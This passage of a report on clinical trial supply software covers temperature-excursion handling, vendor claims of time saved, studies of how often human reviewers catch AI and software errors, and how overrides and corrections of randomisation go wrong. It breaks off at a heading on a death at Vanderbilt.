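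A missing file is fairly easy to handle safely, because the software can keep the kits blocked until the file arrives. The drug company Grünenthal did this in a pilot that Henk Dieteren, its senior clinical supply manager, described to Clinical Trials Arena. If a logger showed an excursion or had no data, the IRT stopped the site from completing the receipt and alerted the sponsor's supply staff.

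A record that ends too early is more dangerous, because the software receives a file that looks normal. Suppose a box arrives on Friday afternoon, a receptionist stops the logger, and a pharmacist finds the box in a warm post room on Monday. The file shows normal temperatures throughout the journey, so the IRT releases the kits. Comparing the end of the record with the date the kits went into the refrigerator would reveal the gap. Oracle's software can store part of the information needed for this check, since authorised users can enter a receipt date earlier than the registration date.

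Even a complete record may not show the drug's actual temperature. The loggers in Nepal took a reading every 30 minutes and could miss shorter temperature changes. Jenkins and colleagues point out that the reading also depends on where the logger sits, how the product is packed and how quickly it warms up. In systems where staff type in the temperature and duration, a misplaced decimal point can change the decision.

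### A logger matched to the wrong kits

Large deliveries may travel in several boxes with a logger in each, so the software needs a record of which kits were packed with which logger. Grünenthal's pilot needed the depot's system, the IRT and the logger company's system to exchange this information, and the companies took a year to get the process ready.

If the depot swaps the loggers for boxes A and B, and only box A overheats in transit, the software will release the spoiled kits in box A and quarantine the good ones in box B. The summary will look plausible because it will show one warm box and one box in quarantine. Suvoda's panel mentioned logger data that nobody could attribute to particular kits, which prompts someone to ask questions. A swap gives no such warning, so the depot has to prevent it, for instance by scanning each box's logger and kits together during packing.

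IQVIA's system also lets staff link every kit in a large delivery to a single logger. This makes a swap impossible, but the same reading is then used for every box, even one that was left in the sun.

### Earlier excursions and outdated limits

Kits in the same box can have different histories. One may have come straight from the main depot, while another first spent a warm afternoon at a regional depot. Software that checks only the latest journey treats them alike. In the earlier example, the kit's four events lasted 6, 5, 9 and 5 hours. A system that compared each event separately with the 24-hour allowance would have released the kit every time, even though the total was 25 hours.

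IQVIA says its system adds up the excursions from successive shipments. According to ELPRO, another logger manufacturer, staff have often had to work out the remaining time allowance by hand from separate loggers and scattered transport records. ELPRO's planned software would total the data from every journey automatically, but people could still enter some events by hand, such as those from storage rooms with their own monitors. If someone forgets an entry, the software will overstate the kit's remaining allowance.

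Like an expiry date, the allowance may change during the trial as stability data come in. Suppose new results cut it from 24 hours to 12. Until someone updates the IRT, it will keep releasing kits at every site with up to 24 hours of exposure. Even after the update, kits released under the old limit will stay on the shelf unless the system assesses them again. If the new results lengthen the allowance, an outdated limit will cause unnecessary quarantines instead.

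The European Medicines Agency wants a second person to check new expiry dates. The same check would suit temperature limits, although the agency's paper does not mention them. The second person should also check which kits the limit covers. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, an IRT can store limits for a type of pack or for a single batch, and a limit set for the pack type may be wrong for a batch with a new formulation.

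### Excursions that nobody reports

Software cannot assess a temperature excursion it has no record of. Almac's *Got a robust process for managing site storage temperature compliance*, a company account, describes a large drug company that already used Almac's platform to assess excursions. An FDA auditor read a trial site's storage temperature logs and found 12 excursions that had gone unreported for two years, so the platform had never received them. A contractor's monitor had visited regularly and was supposed to check that the site was following the reporting process, but had missed all 12. Almac attributes this partly to the monitor's many other duties and partly to the monitor reviewing the logs only after the event.

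Almac's specialists then went through each kit's history in order, assessed all 12 excursions within 24 hours, and concluded that none of the kits needed to be rejected. The sponsor was fortunate, because some of the kits could have reached patients long before anyone looked at the data.

The account is also an advertisement, since the remedy was for the sponsor to have Almac review the logs every month. Almac does not name the sponsor, and the case does not show how common unreported excursions are. But the weakness it describes is probably widespread. *System Integration's Role in Reducing the Likelihood and Increasing Detectability* notes that excursions become more likely and harder to detect as drugs move away from the sponsor's own audited facilities, towards clinics and patients' homes.

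Even with a monthly review, a kit that overheats on the second of the month may reach a patient on the tenth, before the review takes place. In Berlinger's arrangement, sites without a data connection also upload their storage readings once a month. Loggers that transmit continuously would remove most of this delay, as long as someone responds to the alarms.

### Releasing bad kits and rejecting good ones

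A false release (releasing a kit that is no longer fit for use) can expose a patient to a weakened drug or harmful breakdown products. It can also distort the trial's results. If kits in both groups overheat, the drug will look less effective than it is, because the placebo has no active ingredient to lose.

If a false rejection leaves the site with no suitable kit, the patient misses a dose and may drop out of the trial. The harm depends on the disease and on the site's stock. Suppose a spoiled dose would harm a patient ten times as much as a missed one. If the site has only one kit, releasing it does less harm on average than rejecting it when the chance of spoilage is below 1 in 10. If the site has a second suitable kit, rejecting the first does almost no harm, so even a 1 in 1,000 chance of spoilage would be a good reason to reject it.

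The rules described here depend only on temperature, not on stock. There is a good argument for this, since a shortage does not make a drug more stable, and a sponsor under pressure to keep patients in a trial might rationalize releasing doubtful kits. But as a result, a decision that is harmless at one site may leave a patient untreated at another.

In the few cases with published figures, most excursions turned out to be harmless:

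- In Grünenthal's pilot, the IRT quarantined eight deliveries, and staff released the kits after looking at the data.
- Merck KGaA had 110 excursions in a typical trial but only 21 breaches of the stability limits, according to Sensitech's *Streamlined Cold Chain Compliance & Safety*.
- Eight Australian pharmacies in an HIV prevention trial had 26 temperature alarms. Staff corrected each within an hour, too soon for the drug itself to reach the temperature that set off the alarm, according to *Transformation of Australian Community Pharmacies Into Good Clinical Practice Compliant Trial Pharmacies*.

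Rejecting every kit that strays outside its temperature range would waste a lot of good drug, but allowing every drug the same generous time outside its range would not be safe. *Stability of Refrigerated Medications at Room Temperature* lists refrigerated medicines from one institution's formulary, using the manufacturers' guidance. About 23 per cent were stable at room temperature for no more than a day, while 35 per cent lasted between 8 and 30 days. The list covers unopened medicines in a pharmacy's stock, and a sponsor may know much less about a new drug.

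The limits can also compromise the blind. If a sponsor gave placebo kits a longer allowance because they tolerate heat better, some kits in a warm delivery could be released and others blocked, and site staff might guess that the released kits were placebo. Using the stricter limit for all kits avoids this but wastes some placebo.

Someone at the site notices when a kit is falsely rejected, but a false release may never be discovered, because the patient takes the drug and nobody tests it. The vendors' accounts report no laboratory tests of kits their software released, so they provide no evidence of how often it released a spoiled one.

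### How much time automation saves

The best-known figures come from a company account by Dieteren, who analysed about 4,000 earlier Grünenthal shipments and found that 93 had temperature excursions. Obtaining and evaluating the data had taken 29 days on average. In the later pilot, 39 of the 65 shipments had temperature monitors. Eight deliveries were quarantined, and staff released the kits from all of them on the same day.

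Going from 29 days to one is a large improvement, but the comparison is rough. The one-day figure comes from eight deliveries in one trial, and the 29-day figure comes from several years of trials. Dieteren says the earlier cases were slow partly because none was critical and no site needed new stock. The pilot also blocked about 21 per cent of its monitored deliveries, while only about 2 per cent of the earlier shipments had a recorded excursion. Some of that difference may be because the pilot's system also stopped deliveries with missing data, and the old process may have missed some excursions.

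Dieteren later joined Suvoda, one of the companies that built the system. Clinical Trials Arena reported from the Suvoda panel that the new process cut quarantines by 89 per cent. That figure is hard to reconcile with the pilot, and the report gives no numbers behind it. In the later account, the kits were also in quarantine during the 29 days, which would have tied up stock, whereas in the earlier one Dieteren's main worry was that the IRT could have assigned some of them to patients.

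Other vendors report similar savings. Endpoint Clinical's announcement *endpoint and Berlinger Collaborate to Provide Complete Visibility* (2021) puts manual evaluation at 25 days. The company's *From Depot to Dose*, based on a 2025 conference talk, describes a trial with more than 1,800 shipments and 79 excursions. Handling the excursions by hand took 702 hours, nearly nine hours each, and cost €120,500. With the IRT linked to the temperature software, which resolved the non-critical excursions automatically, this fell to 21 hours and €6,400.

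Sensitech appears to describe the same case in its account of Merck KGaA, since it also reports that manual work fell from about 700 hours to 21. But it reports 110 excursions instead of 79, and an average saving of 689 hours, although 700 minus 21 is 679. Neither company explains how it measured the hours. The saving is probably real, because software can clear a minor excursion in seconds, but its size is uncertain.

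Grünenthal's pilot saved time even though authorised staff still made the release decision after the software had blocked the kits and delivered the data. Much of the earlier delay had come from discovering the problem and obtaining the temperature record. Almac's specialists likewise needed only a day for 12 excursions once they had the data. If a sponsor's reviewers already get complete data on the day of delivery, the time saved by automatic release would therefore be well below the headline figures, and the remaining benefit would be mainly in staff hours.

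## How often do human reviewers catch the software's errors?

In experiments, human reviewers have caught between about a fifth and about four fifths of software's wrong answers. They did best at simple comparisons, such as checking pills against a reference photograph, and worst at difficult judgements, such as reading a mammogram. Hospital studies also suggest that a second checker adds little if they already know what the first one decided. All of this evidence comes from outside trial supply. It shows how reviewers tend to fail, but a sponsor can't use it to work out how many spoiled kits or wrong expiry dates its own reviewers would catch.

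### Pharmacists checking pills with AI advice

The experiments closest to dispensing come from a University of Michigan group that trained a model to recognise pills. Before a pharmacy hands over a bottle, a pharmacist compares its contents with the prescribed drug. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025), 30 American pharmacists did this check on screen. Each compared 100 photographs of filled bottles with reference images while receiving the model's advice, and another 100 without it. In each set, 24 bottles held the wrong drug.

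Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the pills' imprint, colour, shape and score line matched the prescription. The other half also saw a chart of the model's confidence. The model normally identifies the right drug 98.46 per cent of the time, but the researchers deliberately included many images it had misidentified. Its advice was to reject 16 of the 76 good bottles and to accept 2 of the 24 bad ones.

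The table gives the share of bottles that pharmacists judged correctly:

| Bottle and advice | No advice | Advice only | Advice with confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, advice to reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, advice to accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, advice to accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, advice to reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Without the model's advice, pharmacists accepted nearly one in five bottles that held the wrong drug. Correct advice from the model cut that share by more than half.

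Lester and colleagues conclude that the confidence chart protects pharmacists against advice to accept a wrong drug, but the evidence is thin because each pharmacist saw only two bottles with such advice. The group with the chart made 25 of 30 decisions correctly, and the group without it made 23 of 30 correctly. Bad advice clearly made pharmacists less accurate when the model wrongly rejected good bottles, and this result is firmer because it rests on 240 decisions per group. Comparisons with the "no advice" column are rough, since those bottles came from a different set of images.

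Pharmacists with the chart also decided faster than those with advice alone. For example, when the model wrongly rejected a good bottle, they took 7.6 seconds instead of 9.3. Advice alone saved no time compared with working unaided.

The pharmacists who followed bad advice were still looking at the filled bottles. Tsai, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, tracked the eyes of what appear to be the same 30 people. About a fifth to a quarter of their fixations went to the model's advice, but they looked at the filled bottle as often as before, and they spent longer on the original images when the advice was wrong. The study also found longer viewing times with the confidence chart, which is hard to reconcile with the faster decisions that Lester and colleagues report.

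The same group later studied pharmacists' trust in the model in *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026). Fifty pharmacists received the model's advice either from the start or only when it contradicted a decision they had just made. After each bottle, they learned whether they and the model had been right, and rated their trust in the model from 0 to 100. A correct answer from the model changed trust by about 3 points on average, and a wrong one by about 16. Trust fell most, by 18 points, when the model's advice contradicted a pharmacist's correct decision to accept a bottle. The experiment does not show whether pharmacists who trusted the model less went on to catch more of its errors.

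Kim and colleagues also found that in 93 per cent of its errors, the model had confused two drugs of the same colour and shape. Those are also the drugs a person is most likely to confuse, so the model and its reviewer may well make mistakes on the same bottles.

### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Doctors have done much worse than the pharmacists at tasks that call for more judgement. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was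 wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

Experience helped, but even the experts were wrong on more than half of the images with a bad suggestion. A smaller breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that more training protected against automation bias.

The mammogram figures compare how radiologists did with good and bad suggestions, so they don't show how the radiologists would have done with none. Some of the 12 images may have been hard to read anyway. A lung pathology trial, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), had pathologists diagnose cases both with and without a model. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 assisted diagnoses. The pathologists got 26 of those right (21.7 per cent) and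 gave the same wrong answer as the model in 93.

In 81 of the 93 missed errors, the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. Only 12 involved a switch from a right answer to a wrong one. Most of the misses were therefore cases the pathologist could not have solved anyway, rather than signs of automation bias, and telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not have helped with those. Across the whole trial, pathologists corrected 477 of their own mistakes with the model's help and went from right to wrong in 32 cases.

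The balance was less favourable in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer on whether the figure was above 25 per cent to match the software's. This corrected a mistake 29 times and introduced one 38 times. Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all assessments, which the study reports as its automation bias rate. Because the total includes assessments where the software was right, the experts accepted a larger share of its wrong suggestions. Time pressure did not make them defer to the software more often, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

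People also correct software less when correcting it is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggested labels for data. They were less likely to fix a wrong suggestion if the fix took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. In trial supply, rejecting a delivery is often more work than approving it, since approval may take one click while rejection means writing a report and finding replacement kits.

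Showing reviewers the software's reasoning does not reliably help them catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians who had received a misleading answer did no better after seeing the model's reasoning, although the estimates are very imprecise.

Withholding doubtful advice can lead clinicians to leave patients untreated, according to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Clinicians deciding how to treat acute respiratory failure became less accurate when they saw wrong predictions. Hiding those predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level, but clinicians still left more patients than usual without treatment they needed. They may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. This effect appeared only among clinicians with no experience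 of AI.

### Does a person with AI do better than either alone?

In the pill experiment, pharmacists and the model together did better than either did alone. Pharmacists judged 91.3 per cent of bottles correctly on their own, 94.2 per cent with plain advice and 93.1 per cent with the confidence chart. Always following the model would have been right 82 per cent of the time.

Most of that gain over the model came from correctly filled bottles. The model wrongly rejected 21 per cent of them, and the pharmacists overruled it often enough to reduce this to between 5 and 8 per cent. They added much less on the bottles that could have harmed a patient. The model alone would have stopped 22 of the 24 wrong drugs, or 91.7 per cent. When the figures in the table are combined, pharmacists stopped 90.5 per cent with plain advice and 95.0 per cent with the chart. These differences are small enough to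 be due to chance. The researchers had also made the model much less accurate than it normally is. If it had been as accurate as usual, the pharmacists would have had fewer mistakes to correct and more opportunities to overrule a right answer.

Results elsewhere in medicine are similarly mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinician and AI together did better than either alone less often than expected. It also cites a randomised study of trial recruitment rather than drug supply. Staff who used AI to look for eligible cancer patients were as accurate as staff who read the charts by hand, and substantially faster.

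Sometimes software appears to perform better alone than with a person using it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided physicians. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the model's lead might now be larger.

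An average accuracy score treats all errors alike, so a reviewer who lowers it slightly may still be worth having if they stop an error that would have reached every patient. But a sponsor can't assume that adding a person to an accurate system makes it more accurate.

### A second person's check

Hospitals had people check each other's work long before they had AI. Westbrook and colleagues (2021) watched staff give medicines to children in hospital, where a second person had to check many of the doses. Their abstract, reproduced in IVTeam's *Double checking and medication administration errors full text*, reports that staff nearly always did the second check but rarely did it independently. Usually the second person already knew the first person's answer, which the researchers call a primed check. Primed checks reduced neither the number nor the severity of errors compared with a single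 check. Each primed check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10 in every 100 wrong kits.

- If the second person starts afresh, and the two tend to miss different kits, only about 1 wrong kit in 100 gets past both.
- If the second person trusts the first and properly examines only 3 kits in 10, about 7 in 100 get past both.

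The first result is optimistic, because both people may confuse two packs that look alike. A person who sees the software's answer before forming their own is also doing a primed check, with the software replacing the first colleague.

The wider evidence on double checking is weak. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2020), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to conclude that two checkers prevent more errors or harm than one. Only one of the three good-quality studies found that double checking reduced errors, and no study found that it reduced harm, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety.

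This does not show that second checks are useless. NursingCenter's *A Literature Review of Independent Double Checks* (2019) notes that five of the studies relied at least partly on errors reported by staff themselves, and that only seven tested for a link between double checking and errors. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that most of the comparative studies did not establish whether the checks were independent. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US safety organisation, argues in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should keep using independent checks, but selectively.

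Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites studies in community pharmacies where second checks found errors in 2.6 to 4.2 per cent of cases, about half of them potentially significant. Pharmacy checkers can compare a finished product with a prescription, which may be why these results look better than those from the wards. The studies don't show how many errors the checkers missed.

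### Why reviewers miss rare errors

About a quarter of the bottles in the pill experiment held the wrong drug. In practice, dispensing errors occur in about 1.5 per cent of prescriptions, according to a figure Lester and colleagues cite, and someone who reviews the output of a well-tested IRT may see thousands of correct results before a wrong one. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, so reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in the experiments.

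Reviewers miss errors partly because their attention fades. Tsai and colleagues list three explanations that researchers have proposed: the task overloads people, its repetitiveness gives them too little to think about, or they get tired. Checking one correct kit after another fits the second explanation particularly well.

Reviewers also have a sensible reason to raise fewer queries when errors are rare. Take a reviewer who spots 90 per cent of wrong kits but also wrongly suspects 2 per cent of good ones:

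| Wrong kits among 10,000 | Wrong kits queried | Good kits queried | Share of queries that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 2,250 | 150 | 94% |
| 10 | 9 | 200 | 4% |

With only 10 wrong kits, the reviewer would raise more than 20 false queries for each correct one. Each query delays a patient and takes up a colleague's time, so the reviewer soon learns to ask only when something looks badly wrong, and less obvious errors go through.

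Trust in the software probably also makes reviewers miss more errors. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one wrong answer from the model lowered pharmacists' trust about as much as five correct answers raised it. If trust changes similarly in practice, reviewers of a system that errs once in 1,000 decisions will regain all their lost trust long before the next error. The pharmacists also learned the correct answer after every bottle, but a reviewer in a blinded trial who approves a wrong kit may never find out and would then count it as another correct result.

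### Warnings that are usually wrong

Software can draw attention to a rare error by raising an alert, but people stop reading alerts that are nearly always false. In WHYY's *Diagnosing digital difficulties in medicine*, Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), reports that physicians were getting 30,000 to 40,000 alerts a month, and that the monitors in his hospital's intensive care units produced 2.5 million. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), who studied drug interaction alerts at a Japanese hospital, warn in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* that such volumes can lead doctors to override important alerts along with trivial ones.

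An ignored alert can be fatal. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011), a case report from a malpractice insurer, describes a patient who moved to a rehabilitation facility with the wrong dose of the heart drug digoxin on her records. The order was for 625 micrograms instead of about 62. The pharmacist's computer warned that this exceeded the maximum daily dose, but the pharmacist overrode the warning without making the call to the doctor that hospital policy required. A nurse gave the drug, and the patient died.

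Overriding a false alarm is the right decision, so a high override rate does not prove that reviewers are careless. The number of mistaken overrides is a better measure. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a language model raised warnings about 77 prescriptions. Pharmacists overrode the warnings for 11 of these (14 per cent), and were correct in ten cases. Working with the model, they missed only one of the 62 prescriptions that the study's reference standard classed as inappropriate.

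This is some of the best evidence that human review of software works. The review probably worked partly because about four in five warnings were justified. However, the test had only two pharmacists. It shows that pharmacists can weed out false alarms, but because the model had flagged all 62 inappropriate prescriptions, it doesn't show whether they would notice one that the model had passed.

Temperature excursions produce many false alarms. All eight deliveries that the IRT blocked in Grünenthal's pilot turned out to be usable. A reviewer who has cleared eight deliveries in a row is likely to expect the ninth to be usable too, and may read its temperature record less carefully.

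### The overdose in San Francisco

In 2013, a UCSF hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The order passed a doctor, a pharmacist, a packaging robot and a nurse with a barcode scanner. Wachter later interviewed the staff, and his book about the case is an unusually full record of what each of them was thinking.

*Wachter's Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* (Salber, 2015) describes a boy with a rare genetic disease who was in hospital for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of the antibiotic Septra twice a day. A pharmacist reviewed the doctor's first order and asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, or one tablet. The doctor typed 160, but the software defaulted to the earlier order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, and multiplied the dose by the boy's weight. The result was 38½ tablets, which implies that he weighed about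 38.5 kg.

The doctor ignored the software's alert, and the pharmacist ignored a second one. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes the pharmacist sharing a room the size of a camper van with three colleagues while alerts for other drugs came up constantly.

The order then went to a $7 million robot, which packed the full amount. Wachter thinks that in earlier days a technician would have started pouring tablets from a jar, stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. Questioning doses was never formally the technician's job, so the hospital may not have realised that automating the packing removed a check.

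The nurse was working on an unfamiliar ward, and the dose seemed large to her. She considered asking the head nurse, but the head nurse was busy, according to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). She also knew that a doctor and a pharmacist had already approved the order. So she scanned the first tablet, and the system indicated that she needed 38 more. She took this as confirmation, but the scanner could only check whether the tablets matched the order, which they did.

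The boy swallowed all the pills without objecting because his mother had told him to expect a lot of them before the procedure. Staff discovered the error only when he complained of anxiety, confusion and tingling, according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016). He then had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

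The four checks were much less independent than they appeared. The nurse relied on the doctor, the pharmacist and the scanner, and the scanner depended on the order that the doctor and pharmacist had approved. Comparing the order with what the boy took at home would have exposed the error at any stage. The pharmacist's first review worked as intended and led the doctor to correct the order, but the correction introduced the much larger error.

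One extreme case cannot show how often such checks fail. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter himself argues that hospitals are far safer with computers than without them.

### What carries over to trial supply

The nurse in San Francisco wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, which would have explained the strange dose. That explanation is always available in a clinical trial, where site staff expect unfamiliar drugs, unusual doses and unexplained changes. An odd instruction from an IRT is therefore less likely to make staff suspicious than the same instruction on an ordinary ward.

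Blinding also hides much of what the reviewers in these studies could see. The nurse could see a cup full of tablets, and the Michigan pharmacists could compare imprints and colours, whereas a pharmacist in a blinded trial has a kit number to check. Matching two numbers is easier than telling similar pills apart, so site staff may well catch more than four in five cases where someone has picked up the wrong box.

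A barcode scanner at a site, like the nurse's scanner, only checks whether the kit matches the IRT's assignment, so it cannot detect a wrong assignment. Detecting one requires evidence independent of the assignment records, such as the blood results that revealed the reversed code in the NIRVANA trial.

Reviewing an excursion is a different task. It is close to a simple comparison if the reviewer has the full temperature record and a written limit, and the pill experiments may then be a fair guide. But if the stability data are incomplete and the reviewer has to judge whether the drug is still good, the task is more like reading a mammogram, and the software's recommendation could strongly sway them. The studies described here tested neither version, and none followed reviewers for months, though a supply manager might work with an IRT for that long before it makes a serious mistake.

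The hospital findings apply most directly to expiry dates, because the European Medicines Agency asks for a second person to verify each new date in the IRT. The check is independent if that person writes down the date from the certificate before opening the IRT, and primed if they see the date in the IRT first. Both kinds of check leave the same signature in the record, so an inspector could not tell them apart.

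## What happens when people override or correct the system?

A reviewer who notices a wrong assignment can protect the patient only if the system lets someone act on it. But people who step in also make mistakes. In one trial, a staff member trying to correct a bottle mix-up gave a second patient the wrong treatment. At an American hospital, a nurse overrode a drug cabinet and took out a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. One person should be able to unblind a patient or stop a treatment at once. An override that releases drug should normally need a second person, and nobody should erase the original assignment.

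### Unblinding a patient in an emergency

The European Medicines Agency's reflection paper on IRTs says the investigator should be able to unblind a patient in an emergency without contacting the sponsor, whose staff may be off duty in another time zone. The system should be accessible 24 hours a day if the trial needs emergency unblinding.

The agency's 2023 guideline adds that sponsors should test the unblinding process and have a backup for when the online system is unavailable. Before a patient at any site receives any drug, someone should also verify that the site can unblind. The sponsor's tests can't show this, because an investigator's account may never have been activated or their password may have expired.

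An investigator acting alone could type the wrong patient number and then treat the patient for the wrong drug. Showing the patient's year of birth on the confirmation screen would catch many of these mistakes and take only a few seconds. Requiring a colleague's approval would catch more, but the delay could harm the patient more than the occasional mistake would.

### Assigning a kit while the system is down

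The European Medicines Agency says every IRT needs a disaster recovery system. The provider should prepare for outages so that people can intervene manually, document what they did and update the system once it is running again.

The last step, entering manual assignments into the IRT, is easy to neglect. Suppose the IRT fails and the help desk assigns kit 4107 to a patient by telephone from a backup list. If nobody enters the assignment later, the IRT will still count the kit as stock and may assign it to someone else.

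Restoring an old backup can cause the same problem on a larger scale. If the last backup was made at midnight and 12 patients received kits before the system failed at 3 pm, the restored database won't include those 12 assignments. The IRT could then assign the same kits again or reuse the same places on the randomisation list. Someone has to re-enter the missing assignments from the sites' own records before the system assigns anything new.

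The European Medicines Agency's 2023 guideline leaves the frequency of backups to an assessment of the risk, but it is specific about other points:

- Backups should be in a separate physical location and on a separate network, not behind the same firewall as the original data.
- The responsible party should carry out and document tests that restore the complete database and its configuration.
- Contracts with vendors should cover expected downtime and contingency plans.

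The guideline also strongly recommends replicated servers, which hold a second live copy of the data. A live copy would probably have saved the 12 assignments, but it would also repeat a mistaken deletion almost immediately, so a sponsor needs ordinary backups too.

### Releasing a kit and marking one as not dispensed

After someone decides that a quarantined delivery is usable, a user has to change the kits' status in the IRT and may release the wrong kits by mistake. For example, if the sponsor clears kits 2040 to 2044 but the user releases 2040 to 2049, five uncleared kits go into stock.

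Neither of the agency's documents gives a procedure for this step, but the second-person check on changes to individual kits would also suit releases, because a site can dispense a kit as soon as its status changes.

Staff also need a way to record that a patient did not receive a kit the IRT assigned. Oracle's *I titrated up or down in error* gives the example of a patient who takes 5 mg and wants to stay on that dose. A site user raises the dose by mistake, so the system assigns a 5 mg kit and a 2.5 mg kit. The user can correct this by marking the 2.5 mg kit "Not Dispensed to Subject". The system then stops counting that kit towards the patient's dose, so the patient stays on 5 mg if they choose to keep the same dose at the next visit.

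In an unblinded trial, site staff work with the sponsor's monitor and others on the study team to identify which kit to remove. In a blinded trial, site staff can't tell which kit holds the extra 2.5 mg, so they contact the monitor, who gets the kit number from the clinical supply manager and passes it back to them.

This works only if removing a kit leaves the right dose. If the system had assigned a single 7.5 mg kit, the study team would have to find a solution outside the software. The patient also must not have received the kit that is marked as not dispensed. If the patient has already gone home with both kits, the mark corrects the dose in the database, but the patient still takes too much.

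### Bottles 3113 and 3133

A correction that looks sensible to site staff can be wrong for reasons that blinding hides from them. *Applying the intention-to-treat principle in practice* (Yelland, Sullivan and colleagues, 2015) describes a placebo-controlled trial in which each bottle was labelled with its participant's study number. Staff gave participant 3113 the bottle labelled 3133. Nobody noticed for several weeks, until a new participant was assigned number 3133 and staff could not find the bottle. A staff member then gave the new participant the leftover bottle, 3113.

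The two numbers belonged to different treatment groups. If bottle 3113 held the drug and bottle 3133 the placebo, for example, the mix-up worked out like this:

| Participant | Should have received | Received |
|---|---|---|
| 3113 | Drug | Placebo |
| 3133 | Placebo | Drug |

The first participant had already been taking the wrong treatment for weeks. The swap did not correct that error and added a second one. If the staff member had reported the missing bottle, the trial could have prepared a new one with the correct contents for the second participant.

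In a trial with two equal groups, any two bottles hold different treatments about half the time, so the swap had roughly a 50% chance of giving the second participant the wrong treatment. A new bottle would have been right either way. The staff member couldn't see this risk because the capsules were blinded and the swap made the numbers look correct again. Numbering the bottles so that no two at a site differ by a single digit would have made the original mistake less likely.

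### Why statisticians advise against undoing an error

Yelland and colleagues often receive requests to correct an error by deleting the randomisation and starting again. They recommend documenting the error and leaving the randomisation record unchanged.

The bottle case is an example of a correction causing new errors. In another of their cases, staff gave a participant number 8014, the next on the list for the wrong category of patient. A staff member asked the coordinating centre to release the number and randomise the participant again, but by the time the request arrived, the system had randomised someone else from that list. Reusing 8014 would have put the list out of order and made it hard to audit, while skipping it would have left a gap that could unbalance the groups. The investigators kept the original assignment.

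The second reason is the intention-to-treat principle, under which researchers analyse every participant as part of the group they were first assigned to, whatever treatment they later received. This preserves the balance that randomisation created. Deleting an assignment removes a participant who should be in the analysis.

The third reason is bias, because staff who can undo errors may look harder for them in some participants than in others. In an open-label trial, they would look harder at people assigned to the treatment they like less, and in a blinded trial, at people who are doing badly. Even if every correction fixed a genuine mistake, the groups could still end up different.

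This advice protects the record of the assignment but does not require a patient to continue on an unsuitable treatment. Yelland and colleagues describe a participant with high potassium who entered a trial of a treatment that was unsafe for such people. Staff stopped the treatment when they discovered the mistake. For someone who has received the wrong treatment, Yelland and colleagues recommend recording what the person took and asking a clinician, who should stay blinded if the trial is blinded, whether to switch. They consider continuing with the wrong treatment often safest and simplest, depending on the drug and how much of the treatment remains.

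The RECOVERY trial, a large British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with Covid-19, gave its sites a similar instruction. If staff tick the wrong box on the randomisation form and the patient is assigned an unsuitable or unavailable drug, they cannot correct the mistake. The patient should continue with usual care without the study drug, and staff record on the follow-up form whether the patient took the assigned drug and for how long.

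The drawback is a slightly smaller measured effect, as with swapped treatments. A trial designed to show that one treatment is better than another, the kind Yelland and colleagues address, can usually tolerate a few such cases. In a trial meant to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one, the same dilution makes the two look more alike and can favour the wrong conclusion. That is a reason to examine the errors closely in the analysis, but not to delete them.

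Marking a kit as not dispensed is compatible with all this, because it records what the patient received without changing the assigned group.

### The death at Vanderbilt

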